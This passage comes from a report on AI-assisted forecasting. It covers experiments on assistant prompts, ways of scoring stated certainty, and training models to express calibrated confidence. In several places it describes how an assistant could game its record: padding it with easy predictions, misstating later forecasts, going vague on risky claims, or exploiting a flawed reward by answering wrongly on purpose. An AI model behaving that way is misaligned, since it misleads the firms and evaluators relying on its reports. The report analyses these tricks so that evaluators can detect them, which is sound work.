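Over all six questions, the superforecaster prompt reduced error by 24% and the overconfident prompt by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers asked the assistants the questions directly, the overconfident assistant was less accurate on every one, usually by a wide margin. Its estimate of the number of migrants was nearly six times the true figure, while the superforecaster assistant's was 20% too high.

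The Bitcoin question helps explain this. Some people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars, which is a much smaller number. The overconfident assistant's users gave a median forecast about 100,000 times as high as the others', and so came closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecaster prompt did significantly better than the overconfident one, and both still beat the control. The researchers decided to remove the question only after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two prompts needs another test.

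People's prior knowledge could explain much of the conflict with the Nvidia result. An executive with a price chart already has a good idea of next month's price, and a chatbot without live data can add little beyond an opinion. Few people know how many commercial flights operate worldwide on New Year's Eve, so even a biased assistant can help by supplying a sensible order of magnitude. On that question, the biased assistant's users had an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.39 in the control group. The heat-pump firm should therefore expect an assistant to help more with the number of heating installers in an unfamiliar country than with an exchange rate that its treasurer watches daily.

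Parra-Moyano and colleagues compared ChatGPT with a conversation among executives, whereas Schoenegger and colleagues compared a strong chatbot with a weak one. Neither experiment had a group that reconsidered its forecasts without help. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their assistants could in principle have made people less accurate than they would have been alone, though they think this unlikely.

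The two experiments may not conflict on confidence. Schoenegger and colleagues asked people for single figures and did not measure how sure they were of them. The overconfident assistant could have moved people's estimates closer to the truth while also making people far too certain of them. In that case, a firm that used the estimates would have a better central forecast of next year's sales but would prepare too little for missing it.

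### Explanations or probabilities

It isn't obvious whether showing an assistant's reasoning or its probabilities helps people more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on puzzles but included no forecasting tasks.

In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. On their own, they got 37% right. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to 50%, and adding an explanation left it at 49%. Their confidence, measured on a five-point scale, barely changed after they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. As in the Steyvers experiments, explaining an answer made people more confident without making them more accurate.

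Next, 100 people solved similar puzzles, and 80 of these people had help from an AI that was wrong on four out of ten puzzles. The researchers measured how often participants recovered from the AI's errors by rejecting its answer and finding the right one. The 20 people who saw written explanations recovered from 13 of 80 errors (16.2%), and the 20 who saw the AI's probability for each option recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%). The differences among the four types of AI support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also faced different mistakes, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised model called DCNet.

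The order reversed on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People given explanations from ChatGPT-5 recovered from 47.5% of its errors, compared with 35.0% for people given probabilities. The explanation group got 72.5% of all questions right, the AI alone got 60%, and the probability group got 47.0%.

One plausible reason is that readers can compare each step of a verbal argument with the text of the question, whereas a description of shapes is harder to follow. A forecast falls between the two because readers can check only part of it. The finance director can check that two governing parties have yet to take a position, but not the step from that fact to 55%. This is an argument for giving both the number and the reasons, although no group in these experiments saw both.

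People also don't make full use of probabilities. On the visual puzzles, the probability group was right 60.5% of the time. The researchers calculated that a simple rule would have raised this to 69.5%. The rule is to accept the AI's answer when its top option is much more probable than its second, and otherwise keep the person's answer. They calculated this afterwards from the same responses, so the rule would need to be tested on new people and puzzles.

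### When people and AI make the same mistakes

A second opinion is most valuable when it is wrong about different things. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI whose quality they don't know exactly. If the errors of the person and the AI are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI has at least some minimum connection with the truth, the person can always gain by giving it a little weight. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the person has a guaranteed gain only when

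$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{noise in the person's judgment}}{\text{total variation in the person's judgment}}$$

Here γ is the most that the two sets of errors might vary together (their covariance), and δ is the least that the AI's predictions might vary with the truth. Shared errors have to be smaller when the person is a better forecaster. If δ is 0.4 and half the variation in a person's judgments is noise, γ has to stay below 0.2. For an expert with only 10% noise, γ has to stay below 0.04.

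Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction on forecasting and social science questions. Telling a model to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

Different AI models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise".

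That conclusion goes further than the number allows. Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, so the outcome is part of every forecaster's error. Even if two forecasters' probabilities had nothing to do with each other or with events, the correlation of their errors would be

$$\frac{\text{variance of outcomes}}{\text{variance of outcomes} + \text{variance of forecasts}}$$

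If half the events happen and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The models probably share many mistakes, since they learn from much the same text, but the 0.77 figure doesn't show how many. Byun and Wilder's theory avoids this problem by considering how errors vary together for a given outcome. It is still prudent for a firm to give agreement among three assistants much less weight than agreement among three independent opinions.

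Spiro also looked for signs that AI errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. By early 2023, the Metaculus community's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers. They had also moved towards the actual outcomes, and once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining shift towards the models was small and not statistically significant. A 10-point gap between the models and the community was associated with a shift of about a quarter of a point.

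This isn't much reassurance, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. The models Spiro used did not yet exist, so nobody could have copied their answers. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than these models, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. They therefore had little reason to defer to the models, whereas a manager who knows nothing about a country's parliament has more.

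### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The medical experiment gives some support to the concern that clients will prefer advisers who sound sure. First-person hedges reduced people's wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on the five-point scale, and one participant complained that its answers were "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not have this effect. Neither type changed how competent or honest people thought the system was.

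Research on human advisers shows a similar division. In Gaertig and Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), participants received advice before forecasting uncertain events. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they didn't think less of advisers for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for calling one outcome more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to pick the one whose advice acknowledged uncertainty.

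*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) describes five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers noticed when a figure was presented as uncertain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers. The figures were statistics about the present, so the result may not fully apply to forecasts.

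Together, these studies suggest that people hold uncertainty against an adviser mainly when it sounds like a personal failing. "I'm not sure whether parliament will ratify" presents the uncertainty as the adviser's, while "There is a 55% chance of ratification, because two governing parties are undecided" attributes it to parliament. The second wording also gives the firm more information, so in this case being honest also serves the adviser's own interests.

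When an AI assistant has no evidence about how a rival will respond, the uncertainty comes from its own lack of knowledge, and a confident-sounding probability would be false. If admitting this loses the assistant some trust, that is the right result. In the medical experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, so the people who became less willing to use it had good reason. But a company that judged its assistant by how many users came back would have a motive to delete "I'm not sure", even though the participants who saw that phrase gave more correct answers.

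## How to score the certainty expressed in a written forecast

Scoring an assistant's answers against what happened is a better test than counting returning users, provided the score rewards reporting 55% when that is the assistant's actual estimate, rather than a bolder number. Written forecasts are harder to score because someone must first convert the sentences into probabilities.

### Why an honest probability scores best

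Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. As with a reader who misjudges a probability word, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The Brier score is proper because the forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a score strictly proper because no other report does equally well in expectation.

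Some simpler scores fail this test. One is the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome. Someone who believes that ratification has a 55% chance expects a gap of 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495 from reporting 55%, but only 0.45 from reporting 100%. A firm that rewarded small gaps would therefore encourage its assistant to write "Parliament will ratify" when it believed the chance was only 55%. Counting how many forecasts fall on the right side of 50% also fails, because 51% and 99% then earn the same score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that several studies of AI forecasters report this count anyway.

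### Splitting the score into three parts

Suppose an assistant gives 90% to ten events, of which seven happen, and 60% to ten others, of which five happen. For any group of forecasts with the same probability *p*, the average Brier score is

$$(p-\bar{o})^2 + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

where *ō* is the share of events in the group that happened. The 90% group scores 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, the 60% group scores 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, and the assistant's overall score is 0.255. Rearranging the terms gives the calibration, resolution and uncertainty parts that Li and colleagues calculated for Claude Opus:

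| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | (0.2² + 0.1²)/2 | 0.025 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | (0.1² + 0.1²)/2 | 0.010 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.240 |

$$0.025 - 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255$$

Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the questions. Twelve of the twenty events happened, so a forecaster who said 60% every time would score 0.240. That is better than the assistant's score, even though this forecaster does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

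A firm might still prefer the assistant, because its errors are easier to correct. If the firm reads 90% as 70% and 60% as 50%, the calibration error disappears and the score falls to 0.230. No adjustment would improve the score of the forecaster who always says 60%. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but can't improve resolution.

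But with only twenty events, the assistant's resolution may be due to luck. Randomly shuffling the outcomes between the two groups would produce a difference at least this large 65% of the time. The firm would also need new forecasts to test its correction, since it chose 70% and 50% after seeing the results.

### Expected calibration error and its bins

Studies of language models often report expected calibration error instead of the Brier score. To calculate it, researchers sort forecasts into bins by stated probability and measure the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. For the twenty forecasts above, the error is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

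Calibration error depends on how the forecasts are grouped into bins. Suppose nine of ten events forecast at 70% happen, but only seven of ten forecast at 90% do. If each probability has its own bin, the error is 0.20, because both forecasts are 20 percentage points away from the observed frequency. If they share one bin, the average forecast is 80% and sixteen of the twenty events happen, so the error is zero.

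Real tests have the same problem. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, calculated GPT-5.2's error on one set of exam questions in several ways and got 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held about the same number of answers. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, and the three most common made up 78–92% of each model's answers across the tests. Moving the edge of a bin can therefore shift a large block of answers into a different bin.

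Researchers can use the data to choose the number of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. According to *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the error in the calibration estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes about eight times as many forecasts.

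Calibration error would not be a proper score even with better bins. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% has no calibration error. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This second forecaster is far more useful but has a calibration error of about 0.01, because one in five front-runners won instead of one in ten. The second forecaster does have the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that always giving the base rate does at least as well as honest forecasting on every earlier calibration measure.

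A forecaster can also improve a calibration record by deliberately misstating later forecasts. Suppose six of ten events given 50% have happened. If the forecaster then gives 50% to two events that are sure not to happen, the record becomes six out of twelve and the calibration error falls to zero. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes this kind of trick and proves that no reasonable calibration measure can fully remove the incentive when forecasts are made one after another. Some measures do remove it when all the forecasts are submitted in a single batch. For a firm's running record, it is safer to rank assistants by Brier score and use a calibration table, with the number of forecasts in each row, to find out what went wrong.

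### Putting numbers on words

Suppose a report calls ten events "likely" and seven happen. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 70%, the report's Brier score is 0.21. If the reader takes it to mean 90%, the score is 0.25, which is no better than assigning 50% to every event. The score therefore depends on whose interpretation of "likely" is used.

One remedy is a published scale. On the ODNI scale, "likely" means 55–80%, and the midpoint scores 0.211 on these ten events. Even 55%, the worst choice in the band, scores only 0.233. The writer has to adopt the scale before the outcomes are known. Otherwise it is easy to remember "likely" as 80% after a success and 55% after a failure. The drawback is the loss of precision that Friedman and colleagues measured. Scoring against a scale also shows only whether the writer kept to the definitions, not what readers understood.

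Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, treat each phrase as a spread of probabilities, which they can estimate from surveys of readers. A single "likely" then counts partly towards the bin around 60%, partly towards the one around 80%, and so on. If readings of "likely" average 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected Brier score for the ten events is

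$$0.21 + 0.05^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.2225$$

The last term, 0.01, is the cost of the word's ambiguity, which a single number would hide.

Wang and colleagues applied their method to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, using the more detailed CT report to check the X-ray one. Radiologists were generally overconfident when they used strong words such as "likely" and underconfident when they used weak ones such as "possibly". The method turns such findings into advice on wording, such as replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may" when reporting fluid in the lungs. A writer can follow such advice more easily than a formula for adjusting probabilities, though nobody has tested whether radiologists would follow it.

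Researchers have also applied the method to language models. On science questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 0.18 when it stated a probability and 0.07 when it chose a phrase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors were 0.24 and 0.06. The lower errors for phrases don't show that a human reader would get the right impression, because GPT-4o had supplied both the phrases and the probabilities attached to them. Meanings taken from a survey of people worked less well.

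A scorer can ask several people what probability the text implies. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, asked experienced analysts to do this for 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports. Of the 83 forecasts read by two or more analysts, 22 received probabilities at least 50 percentage points apart. Stastny and Lehner treat wide disagreement as evidence that a report made no meaningful forecast. The analysts' own opinions also had some influence. Relative to the average reading, 61% of readings leaned towards the reader's own opinion, whereas about 50% would be expected without bias.

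The inferred forecasts were less accurate than those of a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies. Mandel (2019) disputed that conclusion in *Too soon to tell*. At the least, the comparison doesn't show how accurate the authors' own estimates were, because they never gave the numbers that were scored.

Software can do this scoring much more cheaply. Tao and colleagues trained a small language model to convert hedged sentences into numbers. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. But the researchers kept only 12,762 of 50,000 human ratings, discarding those far from the average rating given by careful raters. The benchmark therefore leaves out much of the disagreement that makes words hard to score. The sentences were also answers to factual questions, not forecasts.

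A firm that wants to correct its assistant's wording can require it to use a published scale and check whether events called "likely" happen 55–80% of the time. To find out how clients interpreted a report, the firm has to ask them, and it should publish the spread of their answers as well as the average.

### Scoring a whole report

In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) scored 14 political outlooks, including two US intelligence estimates. They extracted 237 predicted events and asked readers to infer a probability for each. Other people, who had not seen the outlooks, then researched what had happened. Separating the two jobs matters because someone who knows that a report predicted "instability" may find evidence of it more easily.

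The readers agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70. The outcomes were also difficult to establish. When two raters both reached a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. Automated checking makes mistakes too, and Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one system that used web search. If 5% of recorded outcomes are wrong, a forecaster who is certain of an event gets the best expected score by saying 95%.

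A firm could adapt the method to an AI report as follows:

1. Split the report into single claims, keeping each claim's dates and conditions.
2. Mark which claims someone can check now, which only later and which not at all. For each later one, write down what would count as the event and by when.
3. Record the stated probability or interval. If the report gives only words, have several readers infer a number.
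4. After the deadline, ask someone who hasn't seen the forecasts to establish the outcomes. Use the Brier score for events and the interval score for ranges.
5. Judge the remaining claims against the evidence, checking facts at their source and conclusions for overstatement, as SmoothScore does.

The score depends on how finely the text is divided. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), the calibration error of GPT-4o's stated confidence in its biographies was 0.09 when scored claim by claim and 0.28 when scored sentence by sentence. Anyone comparing two assistants should divide their reports the same way.

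Vague claims usually need rewriting before anyone can check them. Stastny and Lehner illustrate this with an invented report that warns of "widespread internal violence" in a country. They rewrite the warning as a question about whether two groups will have a confrontation that kills at least 100 people within a week, including at least ten on each side. The confident heat-pump memo's line about the rival could become "Will the rival cut the list price of its best-selling model by at least 5% within six months of the plant's opening?" This question is narrower than the original line, because the rival could offer discounts without changing its list price.

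Now suppose the central bank cuts its rate in the fourth month. The two undecided parties back the trade agreement at their meetings, but parliament doesn't vote until January, just after the deadline. Sales reach 37 million euros. The graded memo also said the parties' decision "should settle the matter". Three readers take that to mean 75%, 80% and 85%, and the firm counts the matter as settled if most members of parliament commit themselves within a week.

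| Claim in the graded memo | Certainty | Assumed outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy rate is 4.25% | Fact | Matches the bank's announcement | Correct |
| Rate cut within six months | 80% | Cut in month four | 0.04 |
| Ratification this year | 55% | Ratified in January | 0.3025 |
| The parties' decision settles the matter | 80% (inferred) | Most members commit within a week | 0.04 |
| Sales of 40–60 million euros | 80% interval | 37 million | 20 + 10 × 3 = 50 |
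| Nothing on record shows how the rival reacts | Speculation | A search finds no record | Supported |

After the rate cut and the missed ratification, the average Brier scores are still 0.17 for the graded memo and 0.5 for the confident one. The confident memo's single sales figure of 50 million euros scores 130 instead of 50 when treated as an interval with no width. The firm should report the inferred forecast separately because it depends on the three readers. The firm also can't average the sales score with the Brier scores, because the sales score is in millions of euros.

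The deadline needs to be in writing because an executive who remembers only that parliament ratified the agreement, and not that the vote was late, will credit the confident memo with a correct forecast. The firm still gets access to the neighbouring markets, so in this case the score is harsher than the financial result.

If the memo had given only a lower limit for sales, such as a 90% chance of at least 40 million, the firm could score it with pinball loss, which Xu and colleagues list as a common score for such limits. Each million by which actual sales fall below the limit adds 0.9 points, and each million above it adds 0.1, so sales of 37 million would score 2.7. The interval score is a rescaled sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends.

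### How a good record can mislead

An assistant can improve its record by making its riskiest claims too vague to score. Lehner and colleagues could not determine the outcomes of about a fifth of their events, and scorers should publish the share they cannot settle. They should also choose the questions in advance and give a default score to any that the assistant avoids. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) does this on four-choice questions by treating a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Dropping refusals would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. The equivalent for a yes-or-no event is 50%, which carries a penalty of 0.25. If the firm had asked about the rival's list price, the graded memo would have received that penalty for declining to give a number. That seems fair, since the penalty for a confident wrong guess would have been 1.

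Easy predictions can hide bad forecasts. Suppose the assistant with a Brier score of 0.255 adds 80 obvious predictions at 99%, and all of them come true. Its Brier score falls to 0.051 and its expected calibration error from 0.15 to 0.038, although its forecasts on the original questions are no better. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) similarly warns about models that are uniformly confident on easy material.

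Lehner and colleagues found that people who write outlooks tended to leave out obvious predictions and write mainly about events they considered probable, so 61% of the inferred probabilities fell between 70% and 90%. This makes error scores look worse and resolution look lower, however skilled the writer is. Lehner and colleagues therefore relied on calibration. That is reasonable for old reports whose writers didn't expect a test, but risky for an assistant whose developers know how the firm will score it.

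Comparing forecasters on identical questions avoids much of the problem. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) subtracts a forecaster's Brier score from the market price's Brier score on the same events. Copying the market scores zero, and obvious predictions score almost zero because the market price is accurate on them too.

Forecasters should be compared separately on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the rest has an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A second forecaster, who knows only that the rare events happen 5% of the time but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the other questions, does better overall, with an average of about 0.10. A firm worried about the seizure of its plant might well prefer the first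 forecaster.

Hedging everything is easier to detect. An assistant that always answers 50% has no resolution, so the firm should compare every assistant with one that always gives the base rate.

Prizes for first place encourage forecasters to overstate their certainty. Suppose ten forecasts all depend on one election with even odds. Honest answers of 50% get a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. Someone who bets everything on one party has an even chance of scoring 0, which is perfect, or 1, which is the worst possible, for an average of 0.5. The Brier score is still proper here because honest answers get the better average, but a contestant who wants to finish first has a reason to gamble. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky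 bet can't decide the ranking.

Most firms will have too few outcomes to rank good assistants at all. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many resolved forecasts a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in Brier score between a forecaster and the market:

$$n \approx \frac{0.139}{\text{difference}^2}$$

Detecting a score difference of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and detecting 0.01 takes about 1,400. These figures assume unrelated events with even odds and forecasts that typically differ from the market's by 15 points. A difference of 0.02 is substantial, since a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities scores 0.0225 better than one who is 15 points off. If the heat-pump firm gets two event forecasts in each quarterly memo, it will need almost 44 years to collect 350. Asking the assistant 50 short questions every quarter would cut that to less than two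 years, though related questions provide less evidence.

Testing an assistant on past events is quicker, but the model can sometimes work out the answers even if it has no memory of the events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026. In one published set, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer. For new forecasts, the firm should store a dated copy that nobody can edit. Foresight Arena has each forecaster submit a coded fingerprint of the forecasts before the deadline, which the software later compares with the forecasts.

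Long-range forecasts are the hardest to score. Suppose a firm's assistant gives a 40% chance that a rival will build its own plant in the country by 2036. Before that deadline, the question can normally be settled only if the rival builds. If the firm scores only the forecasts that have been settled after three years, it will count the rivals that built early and leave out those that never will, which makes cautious forecasts look too low. It should instead wait and score all forecasts with the same deadline together, or ask for an additional forecast that it can score sooner, such as whether the rival will apply for a building permit by 2028. A good record on permits would be some reason to trust the assistant's view of the rival's plans, but only weak evidence about its forecasts for 2036. Until the original question is settled, the firm has to judge the 40% mainly by the evidence behind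 it.

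## Training models to state their certainty honestly

Developers can use a proper scoring rule to train an assistant as well as to grade one. Ordinary training uses other rewards, some of which push a model towards sounding surer than it should.

### How training can produce overconfidence

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this stage tends to leave a model's probabilities calibrated. If the model would fit the training text better with the probabilities of a whole group of statements raised or lowered, further pretraining would make that change. GPT-4's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

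Calibration during pretraining doesn't prevent errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training influences whether the model responds "I don't know" or gives a date. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

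"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the way developers grade models encourages them to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give credit for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models each know 70 of 100 answers. One admits that it doesn't know the rest and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 of the remaining 30 right and scores 76, but gives 24 confident wrong answers. A developer who chooses by score will pick the model that guesses.

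Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right then gains by answering, instead of scoring zero for "I don't know", when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > t$$

With a confidence target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but that penalty would make guessing worthwhile above 67% confidence.) A model that gives ratification a 55% chance should answer "yes" under ordinary grading and "I don't know" under this target. The heat-pump firm wouldn't learn the 55% estimate from either answer, so the proposal discourages bluffing but doesn't by itself teach a model to express degrees of certainty.

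Human ratings are the other suspected cause. Developers commonly ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and reward the assistant for answers that the second model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), this process rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. That is plausible because people in the trivia game relied far more on answers with "I am certain" than on those with "I'm not sure", though people might not give higher ratings to the answers they rely on. Alur and colleagues suspected that human ratings have the opposite effect on forecasts, keeping them too close to 50%. Both could be true if raters like a confident tone but dislike extreme percentages.

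### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that discourage guessing. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

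Right-or-wrong grading can't produce OpenAI's order because it gives no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer the same zero. The Brier score can, if "no answer" counts as a 50% forecast. From best to worst, the scores are 0.01 for a 90% forecast that comes true, 0.16 for a 60% forecast that comes true, 0.25 for no answer, 0.36 for a 60% forecast that turns out wrong, and 0.81 for a 90% forecast that turns out wrong. A ranking without percentages still doesn't settle whether a model at 55% should write "likely".

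### Learning from examples

The most direct method is to train a model on many answers that already state a suitable degree of certainty. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) collected GPT-3's answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions and labelled each answer with the model's success rate on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of a type right, every answer of that type was labelled 30%. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training) on the labelled answers.

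The labels were crude, because an easy question within a hard type got a low figure. Some of the skill still carried over. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, better than the 0.34 for a constant estimate. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, and the constant did just as well. In a version with five verbal levels instead of percentages, GPT-3 did slightly better with meaningless names for the levels than with names such as "low". It seems to have learned the levels as a code, with little help from the words' ordinary meanings.

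Eikema and colleagues taught models to report how consistent their own answers were, so unlike Lin and colleagues, they did not need to know which answers were right. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions and, for each answer, calculated the share of the others that did not contradict it. An answer got the hedge "likely" if that share was 55–70%, "very likely" if it was 80–90%, and so on. They used another model to work the hedge into each answer, then fine-tuned the original model on the results. Preparing the data took 15 hours and fine-tuning took about two and a half, on a single high-end chip.

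A faithfulness score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means that the wording has no relation to the model's consistency. Training raised the score of the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the untrained model to express its uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58.

A high score doesn't guarantee helpful wording. The scale assigns "impossible" to any answer with a consistency of 10% or less, and the fine-tuned model used that word in about a third of its answers. A reader who sees "It is impossible that she directed the film" will think the model has evidence that she didn't, when her name was only a guess that the model rarely gave. The method is also risky for forecasts, because a model that always answers "yes" about ratification would learn to call ratification certain.

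### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning requires no examples of good wording, only a score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the model earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and −*q*² otherwise. The expected reward is therefore

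$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The final term penalizes any gap between the stated confidence *q* and the true probability *p*, so the expected reward for a given answer is highest when *q* = *p*. That maximum is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, if "yes" has a 55% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.30 for "yes" at 55% confidence, 0.10 for "yes" at 100%, and 0.20 for "no" at 45%.

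Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier calibration rewards allowed this. If a logarithmic score replaced the squared gap, a model could again gain from answering wrongly on purpose, even with the point for correctness. An answer given with an honest 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

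Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| Training | Correct answers | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 |

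The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward scored the same as one that always claims 100% confidence. It answered 63% of questions correctly, so claiming 100% every time would overstate its accuracy by 37 points, giving a calibration error of 0.37. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The calibration error fell from 0.53 only because the model got more answers right.

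Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replaced the coarse signal of a single right-or-wrong result with a graded one. They sampled several answers to each trivia question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and used Platt scaling to turn that spread into a probability of error. The reward was higher the closer the model's stated uncertainty came to this probability. The gap between the two can safely be left unsquared because the target is already a probability, not an outcome of 0 or 1. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the calibration error on trivia questions was 0.07 with this reward, 0.16 with a squared-gap reward, and 0.34 without training, even when the model was prompted to reason first.

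### Rewarding what a reader concludes

These rewards apply to a number, but a memo's wording also affects what its readers believe. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore scored what a reader concludes from a whole paragraph. They call a model linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if its text allows that reader to make calibrated forecasts.

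The researchers first taught Llama 2 7B to state how certain it was. The model wrote many paragraphs in response to the same request, and another model summarised them in one paragraph, basing the stated confidence in each claim on how often it had appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band as the answer, the summary would state that claim with about 90% confidence. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these summaries.

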